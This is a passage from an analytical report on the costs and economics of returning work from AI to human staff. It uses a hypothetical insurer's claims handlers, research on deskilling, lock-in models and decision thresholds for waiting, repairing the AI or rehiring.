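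The best evidence on higher pay again comes from Visier, which found that returning employees got a 5% raise while colleagues who had stayed got 2%. On a salary of $60,000, the extra three percentage points come to $1,800 a year. Part of that gap may be unrelated to the layoff, because employers rehired high performers at more than twice the rate of other staff, and high performers tend to get larger raises.

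The "$19M mistake" in Visier's headline is a hypothetical cost for the whole finance industry. The calculation assumes that firms laid off 83,000 people, rehired 7.5% of them and paid each an extra 3% on a salary of $100,000. That is about $230 per person laid off, which is a small cost unless returning workers can demand much more than they did in Visier's records.

In SHL's survey, 51% of workers whom AI had replaced said they would want a substantial pay increase before returning, 42% wanted guarantees about job security, and 40% wanted to know how their employer would use AI in their role. Only 8% would refuse to return on any terms, SmarterArticles reports. SHL did not report what employers ended up paying. Forrester, by contrast, predicts that jobs will return at lower wages, although a firm that hires cheaper staff abroad still has to recruit and train them.

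The other costs are easy to list but harder to price:

- **Training.** New handlers have to learn the policies, and former handlers have to catch up on changes since they left.
- **Lower output in the meantime.** New staff work slowly and make more mistakes, and experienced colleagues handle fewer claims while they help.
- **Contract penalties.** The AI supplier may charge for early termination, or the insurer may owe fees until the contract ends.
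- **Software and procedures.** If the insurer has closed the handlers' old system, it needs new screens, letter templates and rules on who may approve a payment.
- **Admitting a mistake.** The executive who promised the savings has to explain the reversal to the board, and customers may ask about old decisions.

None of the surveys gives a dollar figure for any of these costs. Careerminds comes closest to a total, because it asked HR professionals whether bringing roles back had cost more than the cuts saved. But they may not see the software bill or the contract with the AI supplier, in which case the true costs would be higher than they think.

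Axios cites an Orgvue estimate that firms spend $1.27 for every $1 they save from layoffs, counting severance, unemployment insurance and other costs that they often overlook. The estimate is useful for judging whether the layoffs were a good idea. But severance shouldn't affect the decision to take work back from AI, because a firm that has paid it has lost the money whether or not it rehires.

### Bringing outsourced computing back in-house

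Companies that outsourced their computing and later took it back offer older evidence about reversing delegation. In December 2002, JPMorgan Chase signed a seven-year, $5 billion contract for IBM to run much of its computing, and about 4,000 employees and contractors were to move to IBM. In 2004, after merging with Bank One, the bank cancelled the contract and took back the work and the people.

The merger had changed the bank's size and management, and Bank One already preferred to run its own computing, so the reversal does not prove that IBM had done the work badly. Likewise, a firm that rehires after an AI-related cut is not necessarily doing so because the AI failed.

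JPMorgan Chase also had an advantage that the insurer lacks, because the people who knew the bank's systems were still doing the work at IBM and could move back together. When AI replaces claims handlers, no supplier keeps them employed and in practice, so hiring and training new ones tends to cost more as time passes. A firm is therefore likely to spend more on recruitment and training when it takes work back from AI than when it takes work back from a supplier like IBM.

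Taking work back from AI may be easier in one respect than taking it back from an outsourcing supplier. A supplier about to lose a contract may move its best people to other clients, and service may suffer before the handover is complete. The insurer's AI can keep working at the same standard until the last day if its vendor doesn't switch it off, though this helps only if that standard is tolerable for a few more months.

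### The insurer's bill

Suppose the insurer has dismissed all 20 handlers and wants to employ 20 again. Each costs $30,000 to recruit and train, made up of these invented amounts:

| Cost per handler | Amount |
|---|---|
| Advertising, interviews and background checks | $5,500 |
| Three months' pay while learning the job | $15,000 |
| Half of an experienced trainer's time for three months | $7,500 |
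| Equipment and software accounts | $2,000 |
| Total | $30,000 |

For 20 handlers, the total cost is $600,000, or ten months of the AI's savings. Recruitment, the part based on a published average, makes up less than a fifth of that. The insurer may have trouble finding trainers, since it would need the equivalent of ten and has dismissed everyone who used to do the job. Former handlers would need less training but might want higher pay. A 3% premium on the old $100,000 monthly payroll would add $36,000 a year, and a 20% premium would add $240,000.

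The $600,000 also leaves out the harm from mistakes during the changeover. The AI keeps deciding claims during the three months of training, and in the earlier example it made 35 more mistakes a month on unusual claims than the handlers did. If each of those 105 extra mistakes costs $5,000, they add $525,000, nearly as much as recruitment and training. If the contract requires the insurer to keep paying for the AI for a year after it is no longer used, that could add as much as $480,000 more.

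Careerminds found that about half of organizations that rehired did so within six months. By then the insurer would have saved $360,000. If it had paid its handlers three months' severance, or $300,000, and then $600,000 to replace them, it would be $540,000 worse off than if it had kept them, not counting the AI's mistakes.

Taking back only part of the work is much cheaper. An insurer that refilled only five of the 20 jobs after six months would spend $150,000 on recruitment and training. Including severance, it would be $90,000 behind, but it would still save $35,000 a month on running costs and make up the difference in less than three months. This may be why some organizations in the Careerminds survey broke even or came out ahead despite rehiring. Recruiting and training two handlers for the unusual claims would cost $60,000, the equivalent of one month of the original saving.

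## How taking work back gets harder with time

The insurer's $600,000 estimate for employing 20 handlers again assumes that it can find suitable people and train them in three months. That becomes less likely the longer the AI does the work. Former handlers get out of practice, fewer beginners learn the job, the insurer rearranges its procedures around the AI, and other insurers may close their claims departments too. If switching back to people becomes expensive enough, the insurer may keep an AI it knows is worse than they are, a situation economists call lock-in.

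### Deskilling among doctors and programmers

Deskilling is the loss of ability through lack of practice once a machine does the work. The best-known evidence involving AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, and the researchers compared the examinations done without it with ones from the three months before it arrived. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

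Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they started, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

On days when the AI was on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations. They had done at least as well before they had any AI, but a comparison using only the later months would suggest that AI had raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same problem exaggerated the benefits of AI in earlier randomized trials. It could also affect the insurer's holdout. If the people handling the held-out claims spend the rest of their week approving the AI's decisions, they may get worse at the job, and the AI will look better by comparison.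 Comparing their work with a baseline from before the handover would reveal the decline.

The Polish study has several weaknesses. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months, and thought their habits might have changed instead. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to distinguish hurry from loss of skill. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand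 also saw the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates had been partly luck. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

A later study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. The study was too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points. Its percentages are also not directly comparable with those from the Polish study, which measured adenomas.

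The results may differ because the Polish doctors knew the AI would be back within days, while the Norwegians had to manage without it. If so, the Polish doctors may have concentrated less on days without AI but kept their skills. That would make it easier for an insurer to take work back, because people can change a habit faster than they can relearn a skill. But this is speculation, and the two studies differed in many other ways.

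Other evidence from medicine is thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study, and the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal. In all this research, doctors still did the colonoscopies themselves while the AI pointed things out on the screen. An AI that decides claims takes away much more of a handler's practice, so handlers might forget more than these doctors did.

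For programmers, the most relevant experiment is by Shen and Tamkin (2026). *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) reports that participants who delegated their coding tasks to AI learned the least. Those who used AI but stayed mentally engaged learned more, though still less than people who worked without it. The experiment measured how well people learned something new, so it is better evidence about trainees than about experts losing their skills.

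### A model of losing and regaining skill

Caosun and Aral, who work at the MIT Sloan School of Management, use a simple equation for how a worker's skill changes. S is the worker's current skill, S̄ is the highest level that worker could reach, and u is the share of the work done with AI, from 0 to 1. The constant κ (kappa) sets how fast people learn and forget:

dS/dt = κ(1 − u)(S̄ − S) − κuS

The first term is learning. It is larger when the worker does more without AI and still has a lot to learn. The second term is forgetting, which is larger when the worker relies more on AI and has more skill to lose. Multiplying out the brackets gives a shorter form:

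dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

If u stays constant, skill moves towards S̄(1 − u). A worker who uses AI for 90% of the job therefore ends up with 10% of their potential skill. The change is fast at first and slows as the worker approaches that level:

S(t) = S̄(1 − u) + [S(0) − S̄(1 − u)]e^(−κt)

Suppose the insurer keeps a few fully skilled handlers, who use AI for 90% of their work. With S̄ = 1 and κ = 0.3 a year, a value Caosun and Aral use for illustration, the handlers' skill falls from 1 to about 0.59 in two years. If they then stop using AI, they need about 4.7 years to get back to 0.9. The table applies the equation to other periods.

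| Years with AI doing 90% of the work | Skill at the end | Years without AI to regain 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 6.5 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 7.3 |

In this model, most of the damage to people's skills happens early. Going from six months to two years of AI use adds almost four years to the recovery, while going from two years to five adds less than two. Recovery is slow because people learn less from each month of practice as they approach their full potential. But it never takes more than 7.3 years, so deskilling alone delays taking work back but doesn't prevent it.

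These numbers are illustrative, and κ probably varies a lot between tasks. It must be much higher for routine claims if someone can learn to handle them in three months. With κ = 3, handlers would lose nearly all the skill they could lose within two years, but would need only about nine months to get back to 0.9. The slow recovery in the table is more plausible for unusual claims, such as house fires with a disputed cause, where good judgement takes years to develop. The equation also uses the same rate for learning and forgetting, although an expert returning to a job may well improve faster than a beginner.

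Managers who understand all this may still choose to let skills decline. In the same model, a worker's output is:

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, β is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill, and γ reflects that firms delegate the easiest tasks first. If all three equal 1 and a manager discounts future output by 10% a year, the manager's best choice is to have AI do 12.5% of the work. Output immediately rises by 11% because the worker is still fully skilled. It then declines as skill fades, drops below its old level after about seven years, and settles 1.6% below that level. The manager accepts the later loss because the earlier gains outweigh it.

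Managers who expect to leave soon give even less weight to the loss. In another of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager with a three-year horizon has AI do 26% of the work, while a worker planning ten years ahead would choose 14%. The worker's skill eventually settles at 0.75 under the manager's choice and 0.86 under the worker's.

The model assumes that using AI always reduces skill, so it can't describe an AI that teaches people. It also leaves out new abilities that workers may gain, such as judging AI output. Caosun and Aral acknowledge both limits.

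### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

Even if experienced handlers keep their skills, they will eventually retire. Their replacements would normally start on routine claims and move on to harder ones, but routine claims are the easiest work to delegate to AI. If the insurer stops hiring beginners, it will save money at first but run short of experts years later.

Some evidence suggests this is happening. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that used US payroll records to compare occupations with different exposure to generative AI. By June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

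Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger of 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Firms that adopted generative AI sharply reduced junior hiring compared with firms that didn't, while their senior employment hardly changed. The change came mostly through hiring rather than layoffs, so layoff counts would miss it.

Official bodies are more cautious about AI's role. According to Catrinescu, the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a cooling economy, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, finds that the role of language models "appears to be limited". The International Labour Organization estimates that only 6.1% of employed young people work in occupations highly susceptible to disruption by AI. Some hiring plans have also improved. US employers surveyed in spring 2026 planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates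 than the year before, after planning a 2.4% cut the previous autumn.

These findings are compatible, because AI could greatly reduce junior hiring in a few occupations without much effect on youth employment as a whole. The payroll research and the study of firms are better suited to detecting such an effect, but neither fully isolates it. Exposed occupations differ from others in ways besides their exposure to AI, and firms that adopt AI early may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

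Suppose the insurer keeps two experienced handlers for unusual claims, who will both retire in eight years. If a beginner needs five years to learn the work, the insurer has to hire two trainees within three years, although it has no immediate use for them. At $5,000 a month each, they would cost $600,000 over five years. A manager who expects to leave before the handlers retire has little reason to spend that money.

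The trainees would also need suitable work to learn from. Catrinescu argues that new experts can develop only on tasks that AI doesn't cover, and that these become fewer as AI improves. In her simulation of a firm, junior hiring eventually recovers because juniors with AI can do some of the work of more expensive seniors, but too few of those juniors become experts. The firm loses no output until 2032, but the loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The dates deserve little weight, since Catrinescu assumed how quickly firms would adopt AI and had no measurement of how quickly it absorbs expert knowledge. The long delay is more informative, because a firm in this position would see nothing wrong in its output for years.

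A single insurer could avoid the problem by hiring experts from competitors. Brookings points out that this fails if the whole industry stops training juniors. Experts hired from outside also wouldn't know the insurer's clients or history.

For now, experienced people may be easier to find. Catrinescu cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that people with more than ten years' experience made up 30% of applicants for entry-level jobs in May 2026. An insurer that takes work back soon might therefore hire experts more easily than one that waits ten years.

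### Procedures, records and suppliers

After the handover, other parts of the business start to depend on the AI. The insurer might redesign its claim form to suit the AI, have builders send photographs straight to it, and promise customers a decision within an hour. Each change may be sensible, but the insurer would have to undo or replace it if people took the work back. If redoing one procedure costs $10,000 and the insurer adds ten a year, these procedures alone would add $300,000 to the cost of taking the work back after three years. Johnson and colleagues' study of abandoned algorithms similarly found that organizations had more trouble dropping systems that other processes depended on.

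Claim files also gradually stop showing how a person would reason about a claim if the AI stores only a decision and a standard explanation. Experienced handlers may have noted why they doubted a plumber's report or made an exception for a customer. New handlers who learn from recent files would pick up the AI's mistakes along with its good decisions.

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers can overlook the loss of expertise when AI takes over work. The AI's output looks like the work people used to do, so managers assume it has replaced those people's abilities too. They hire fewer people and rely more on outside platforms, while the firm loses the people who understand its systems and can deal with new kinds of failure. Rohde draws mostly on research about software development and does not measure the effect, so it is unclear how common it is or how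 much harm it does in other work.

Dependence on a supplier can also become expensive. Suppose an insurer pays $40,000 a month for the AI, the handlers would cost $100,000 a month, and both make equally costly mistakes. If going back to the handlers costs $600,000, that adds $25,000 a month over two years. An insurer that wants to recover its money within two years would therefore keep the AI until the supplier's fee rose above $125,000 a month. If going back cost $1.2 million, the limit would be $150,000. A supplier that knew these figures could charge well above what the handlers would cost.

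### When other firms adopt AI too

Whether an insurer can go back to using human handlers also depends on its competitors. Suppose 50 insurers each dismiss 20 handlers at about the same time. At first, 1,000 experienced people are looking for work, which makes rehiring easier. If 30% of those remaining retire or settle into other occupations each year, 240 are left after four years and 168 after five. Ten insurers that each wanted 20 handlers would need 200 in total, which they could find after four years but not after five.

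The economist Brian Arthur explained in 1989 how the choices of others can keep people using an inferior technology. In his model, a technology's value is its own merit plus a bonus that grows with the number of people already using it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, lists three sources of this bonus: users learn from experience, products work better when others use them too, and production gets cheaper at scale. Adopters with different preferences choose one after another, so a chance run of early choices can give the worse technology a lead it never loses.

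Suppose claims handling is worth 10 points to an insurer when people do it and 8 when AI does. Each option gains 0.1 points for every other insurer that uses it, perhaps because insurers that use people support a training college for handlers, and those that use AI fund improvements to it. If 30 insurers use AI and five use people, the next insurer to choose gets 11 points from AI (8 + 3) and 10.5 from people (10 + 0.5), so it chooses AI. It would get 13.5 points if it and the other 35 all used people, but no insurer can bring that about by switching alone.

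Hila adapts Arthur's model to AI delegation by letting the quality of the results change as more people adopt it:

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

Hila argues that the quality of AI results may rise at first but falls once adoption passes some threshold, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. Each user's gain from delegating can still rise, because the bonus from having more users can outweigh the lower quality. Suppose the gain is quality divided by effort, plus 0.1 for each user. If effort is 2 and quality falls from 8 to 6 as the number of users grows from 10 to 50, each user's gain rises from 5 to 8. People who check their work carefully may then feel forced to delegate as much as everyone else to keep up.

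The result depends heavily on r. If r were 0.01 in the same example, each user's gain would fall from 4.1 to 3.5, and people would have less reason to do what others do. Hila's paper concerns individual users and does not estimate r. For insurers, r may well be small, since a claims AI doesn't obviously work better for one insurer when a competitor uses one too. Hila also expects some users to keep checking carefully, and thinks institutional rules could stop others from giving up checking.

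### The reverse big push

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that share a local market and affect each other through their customers' incomes. A firm with a team of specialists can charge more for its work but has to pay their salaries even when business is slow. A firm that automates saves those salaries and pays an outside AI supplier for each job. Specialists spend part of their pay locally, so each firm that dismisses its team leaves the others with fewer customers.

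Suppose a team costs $100,000 a month and its members spend half their pay at local firms. Each firm sells $350,000 of services a month if all firms keep their teams and $300,000 if all automate. After paying for AI, a firm with a team keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales and an automated firm keeps 40 cents. The firm with a team then pays the team out of what it keeps. The table shows one firm's monthly profit, depending on what the others do.

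| | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm has a team | $145,000 | $110,000 |
| This firm automates | $140,000 | $120,000 |

This firm does best by doing what the others do, whether they keep their teams or automate. Every firm would earn $25,000 a month more if they all had teams than if none did, but a firm that rebuilt its team while the others stayed automated would lose $10,000 a month.

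Banerjee and Wang then add a one-off cost for switching in each direction. A firm that automates pays to integrate the AI, and a firm that rebuilds its team pays for recruitment, training and the restoration of its old routines. Firms get chances to reorganize at random times. A firm that puts off rebuilding can still do it at the next chance, so what matters is the cost of paying now instead of later:

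rF/(r + ρ)

F is the cost of rebuilding, r is the discount rate (not the bonus in Hila's equation) and ρ is the average number of chances per year. With F at $600,000, a 10% discount rate and one chance every two years, the result is $100,000. A firm will rebuild only if it expects the team to add at least that much to its profits, after discounting, before the next chance.

In the example, having a team adds at most $5,000 a month, and only when all the other firms have teams too. That is worth $100,000 over the expected wait, just enough to cover the cost. If even a few of the other firms had automated, the gain would not cover the cost, so the recovery would never start. When switching costs are low, expectations can determine the outcome. Firms starting from the same number of teams rebuild if they expect the local market to grow and automate if they expect it to shrink.

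This is a theoretical result, and its assumptions fit some businesses better than others. An insurer that sells policies across a country hardly depends on what its former handlers spend. The effect is also weaker if dismissed workers soon find other jobs and keep spending locally. Falling wages make recovery easier too, because teams become cheaper to rebuild. But the model keeps the cost of rebuilding fixed. If skilled people became scarcer as more firms automated, that cost would rise and recovery would be even harder.

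### Forces that weaken lock-in

Competition between AI suppliers offers some protection. Switching to a rival AI might cost the insurer $60,000 once, or $2,500 a month spread over two years. If the rival also charged $40,000 a month, the current supplier could raise its fee only to about $42,500 before switching became cheaper. To keep this option, the insurer needs its own copy of its records and a set of old claims to test the rival on. But switching would not return any work to people, and the insurer would still depend on AI if every available model handled unusual claims badly.

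AI could also make it cheaper to train people. If a good AI tutor halved the three months of training, the cost of each new handler would fall from $30,000 to $18,750, and the total for 20 from $600,000 to $375,000. Supporters of AI tutoring often cite the psychologist Benjamin Bloom's finding that students tutored one-to-one did better than those taught in groups by about two standard deviations. Brookings accepts that AI could provide such tutoring but says most students use it to get answers, a claim based largely on one professor's experience with students. An employer has more control than a university over how its trainees use AI, though it would still have to check that the tutor doesn't teach the AI's own mistakes.

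The Norwegian trial provides little evidence that working with AI trains people by itself. Pedersen and colleagues' seven less experienced doctors found a polyp in 31.9% of examinations before they had the AI and 39.5% while they used it. The rate was 36.3% after the AI was removed, which was not significantly better than at the start after adjusting for differences between the doctors. Some of the doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase, so a modest lasting benefit is still possible. A system built for teaching might also do better than this one, which was meant only to find polyps.

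The AI may also improve until it does the work better than people could. Losing the ability to return the work to people would then harm the insurer less, because the AI would no longer be the worse option. The insurer would still need some people for times when the AI fails.

The insurer's lock-in also depends on how bad the AI is. If each mistake on an unusual claim costs $5,000, the AI in the earlier example costs $105,000 a month more than 20 handlers, including its mistakes. Switching back to handlers would pay for itself in under six months, or in under a year if the cost of switching had doubled to $1.2 million. If the AI cost only $10,000 a month more than the handlers, switching back would take five years to pay for itself, or ten at the higher price. Lock-in is therefore most likely when an AI is only slightly worse than people, and an insurer would also need to check thousands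 of claims to notice such a small difference.

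## Deciding whether to repair, wait or take the work back

An insurer that knows its AI is worse than its old handlers still has to decide whether to hire new handlers or wait for the supplier to fix the fault. Hiring would waste $600,000 if the fix came next month, but the fix may never come, and the AI would keep making mistakes while the insurer waited.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose, as before, that the AI makes mistakes on 3% of claims and the handlers made them on 2%. If each of the AI's 100 extra mistakes a month costs $1,000, together they cost $40,000 more than the $60,000 the AI saves, and the insurer could end that monthly loss by taking the work back.

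If an upgrade fixes the fault with probability p each month, the average wait is 1/p months and waiting costs $40,000/p on average. Waiting and going back cost the same when:

40,000/p = 600,000, so p = 40,000/600,000 ≈ 6.7%

At that probability, the average wait is 15 months. If a fix is less likely than this, going back is cheaper.

The cost of taking the work back tends to grow as former handlers find other jobs and get out of practice. If that cost reaches $900,000, the threshold falls to 4.4%.

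| Monthly chance of a fix | Average wait | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper if going back costs $600,000 | Cheaper if going back costs $900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | $400,000 | Waiting | Waiting |
| 5% | 20 months | $800,000 | Going back | Waiting |
| 3% | 33 months | $1,330,000 | Going back | Going back |

With a 5% chance of a fix, the insurer should take the work back now. If its managers wait until taking it back costs $900,000, they can then correctly show that keeping the AI is cheaper, but only because they waited, since the AI will not have improved.

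### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out some factors that would make waiting look better. The insurer pays for new handlers at the start, while the losses from waiting are spread over months. If it discounts future money by 1% a month, the threshold falls from 6.7% to about 5.7%. New handlers also need three months of training, during which the AI keeps making mistakes. Allowing for this delay without discounting lowers the threshold from 6.7% to about 5.6%.

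If the fix arrives after the insurer has taken the work back, the insurer will probably want to delegate it again. Three months' severance for 20 handlers would cost $300,000, which would bring the full cost of taking the work back to $900,000 and the threshold to 4.4%. If the insurer never delegated the work again, it would avoid the severance but give up $60,000 a month from the day the fix arrived.

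Harm to claimants, by contrast, is a reason to take the work back sooner, and a manager who counts only the insurer's own costs will wait too long. Suppose each extra mistake also costs a claimant $500 that never appears in the insurer's accounts, perhaps because some people give up on valid claims. The monthly loss is then $90,000, and the insurer should take the work back unless the chance of a fix is above 15%.

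The calculation also assumes that the insurer knows p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 15%, if the supplier understands the fault, or 2%, if it doesn't. Waiting would then cost $267,000 or $2 million, an average of $1.13 million, which is nearly twice the cost of going back. Using the average p of 8.5% instead would make waiting seem cheaper than going back.

A deadline limits that risk. Waiting six months, then going back if the fault remains, costs the insurer about $576,000 on average, slightly less than going back at once. But if the cost of going back rises to $700,000 during those six months, the average becomes $639,000, and going back at once is cheaper.

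### Repairing the AI or returning part of the work

The insurer can also pay for a repair. Suppose the supplier offers to retrain the AI on the insurer's own files for $50,000, which takes a month. The attempt costs $90,000 once the month's losses are included. If the alternative is to spend $600,000 on taking the work back, the repair is worth trying as long as its chance of success is above 15%. A second attempt would have to meet the same standard, but if the first one failed, that suggests the supplier doesn't understand the fault. The insurer should test the retrained AI on old claims before accepting that the fault is gone.

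Returning part of the work to people may be better than either waiting or taking it all back. Suppose 35 of the 100 extra mistakes are on unusual claims, and two handlers could prevent them. The handlers would cost $60,000 to recruit and train, and $10,000 a month to employ. Including that monthly cost, the monthly loss would fall from $40,000 to $15,000, so the insurer would recover the $60,000 in under three months.

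It could then wait longer before taking back the rest of the work. Hiring the other 18 handlers would cost $540,000 and end a loss of $15,000 a month, so it is worthwhile only if the monthly chance of a fix is below 2.8%.

### Why a firm may be right to stay put

A firm can have good reasons to keep a system that is currently worse than the alternative. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) shows why, using a model of a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product moves unpredictably. Entering and leaving each have a cost that the firm can't recover. The firm should enter only when the price exceeds its running costs plus the interest on the cost of entry by some margin. It should leave only when the price has fallen below its running costs by more than the interest on the cost of leaving. At prices in between, it should stay where it is, whether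 in the market or out of it.

Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect outlasts its cause. In Dixit's numerical examples, hysteresis was significant even when the unrecoverable costs were small.

Delegating claims to AI is like entering a market, and taking them back is like leaving it. Suppose the AI costs the insurer $10,000 a month more than people would, or $120,000 a year, and the interest rate is 10%. If that extra cost were certain to continue forever, it would equal a loss of $1.2 million today, so the insurer would be $600,000 better off if it spent $600,000 to end it.

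Now suppose that in a year the loss will either double or disappear, with equal chances, and then never change. Going back today still gains $600,000 on average. An insurer that waits a year pays for new handlers only if the loss doubles, in which case going back gains $1.8 million. After allowing for the 50% chance and a year's interest, waiting is worth about $818,000 today. The insurer should therefore wait, even though going back now would also be profitable.

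With these numbers, an insurer that was certain about the future should take the work back if the AI lost more than $5,000 a month. Under this uncertainty, it should do so immediately only if the AI lost more than $30,000 a month. The $40,000 loss in the main example is above both limits, but many smaller losses would fall between them. In those cases, an insurer already using the AI could be right to keep it, while another insurer with the same claims and access to the same AI could be right to keep its handlers. A firm's continued use of an AI is therefore weak evidence that the AI does the work better than people.

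A related economics paper, *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989), finds that the range in which firms stay put tends to widen as unrecoverable costs grow, and that well-established firms are more likely to leave when shocks last longer. By the same reasoning, an insurer should be quicker to take work back from an AI if the fault looks permanent than if it looks temporary.

Leaving the workforce as it is can also be best for a whole region. In Banerjee and Wang's model of local service firms, the best policy is to rebuild human teams at every opportunity if enough of them survive, to let automation continue if too few do, and to change nothing in between. If switching costs are small, this middle range disappears. Individual firms may still be too slow to rebuild, because they ignore what their payroll adds to other firms' sales.

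### A model in which the work never returns

One recent theoretical result seems to rule out taking work back at all. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model an organization that gives each task to whichever person or AI has the lowest risk-adjusted cost:

risk-adjusted cost = C + λR

C is the direct cost, R is the risk of errors and other harm, and λ (lambda) converts that risk into money. At the insurer, a handler costs $10 a claim plus $20 for mistakes (2% of $1,000), or $30 in total. The AI costs $4 plus $30 for mistakes, or $34 in total.

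In this model, once an AI is strictly cheaper than a person, the best allocation never gives the task back to that person. This result depends on four conditions: the person's cost stays fixed, the AI's cost never rises, switching costs almost nothing, and no rule requires a share of human work. Under those conditions the conclusion is close to obvious, since the AI starts out cheaper and stays cheaper.

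Organizations often don't meet the conditions. For example, a storm season or a bad update can raise the AI's error rate. Banerjee and colleagues list higher AI risk, better-trained people, new regulation and switching costs as possible reasons for taking the work back. The result also applies to true costs, but organizations act on estimates. If an insurer delegated claims because it saw the $4 and overlooked the $30, the AI was never cheaper, so the result gives the insurer no reason to keep it.

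The model is more useful for calculating how far a fix must lower the AI's error rate. The AI's risk-adjusted cost equals the handlers' when its error rate is 2.6%. Below that rate the insurer should prefer the AI, even though at 2.5% it would still make more mistakes than the handlers. A partial improvement may therefore be enough, at least if the $1,000 per mistake includes the harm to claimants.

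### Is AI improving fast enough to justify waiting?

AI is improving quickly, which strengthens the case for waiting, but not all of that progress would help the insurer. Banerjee and colleagues cite data showing that the price of running language models has fallen rapidly, though unevenly across tasks. But a lower price doesn't prevent mistakes, and even if the AI were free, the insurer would only break even, saving $100,000 a month on handlers and losing the same amount to extra mistakes.

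Progress in quality matters more. In METR's trials with software developers, AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, but METR thought it was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. If the insurer's AI took a year to improve by a similar amount, waiting would cost $480,000, which is less than taking the work back. The difference is small, and would disappear if claimants' losses were counted. AI may also improve faster at programming than at other work, because developers can test code automatically and AI companies have strong reasons to make their models better at it. In Epoch AI's tests on its own work, recent models still fell short of the standard it sets for employees.

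The chance of a fix depends heavily on the cause of the fault. If the AI misreads long reports from plumbers, a better model will probably help. If it makes mistakes because nobody gives it the notes from phone calls, a better model won't have them either, so the insurer would have to change its own procedures instead of waiting for the supplier.

The insurer can roughly estimate p from the supplier's record. If the insurer reported ten faults last year and the supplier fixed three of them within six months, the chance of a fix was about 5.8% a month, which is below the threshold. Ten faults are too few for a precise estimate, but they are better evidence than the supplier's sales claims. If the supplier releases a new version only every four months, waiting is justified only if each release has at least about a 27% chance of fixing the fault.

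### Escalation of commitment

Managers may keep a failing system because they chose it, a tendency psychologists call escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had business students play an executive who allocates research money between two divisions of a company. Some students chose which division to support and then learned that it had done badly. They then gave that division an average of about $13 million out of another $20 million. Students who learned that somebody else had made the failed choice gave it about $9 million.

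*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a later meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), found that people tend to commit more when they are responsible for the original decision and when they have already spent a lot. Much of this research uses students and imaginary money, so it is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how much it costs real companies.

Escalation can look just like the sensible patience in Dixit's model, because in both cases the firm keeps a system that is losing money, but the reasons differ. The insurer should consider the cost of hiring new handlers, which it can still avoid, but not the money it has already spent on installing the AI and paying severance.

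A manager's bias can most easily affect the estimate of p, the monthly probability of a fix. An executive who wants to keep the AI needs p to be above 6.7%, and could propose 10% without anyone being able to prove it wrong. Somebody who didn't choose the system should therefore make the estimate and write it down. If p were 10%, there would be only an 8% chance of going two years without a fix, so if that happens, the insurer should stop believing the estimate.

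### Algorithm aversion

Organizations can also give up on an AI too soon. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether to rely on a statistical model or human judgement. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a person.

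However, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible if people start with high expectations and lose confidence after seeing errors. In that case, the insurer may delegate too readily and then overreact to the first embarrassing mistake.

Suppose the error rates were the other way round, 2% for the AI and 3% for the handlers. A newspaper reports that the AI refused a widow's valid claim, and the board orders the handlers to take over. The insurer would pay $600,000 to return the work to them, lose $60,000 a month in savings and make 100 more mistakes a month. Before giving that order, the board should ask how often the handlers used to refuse valid claims.

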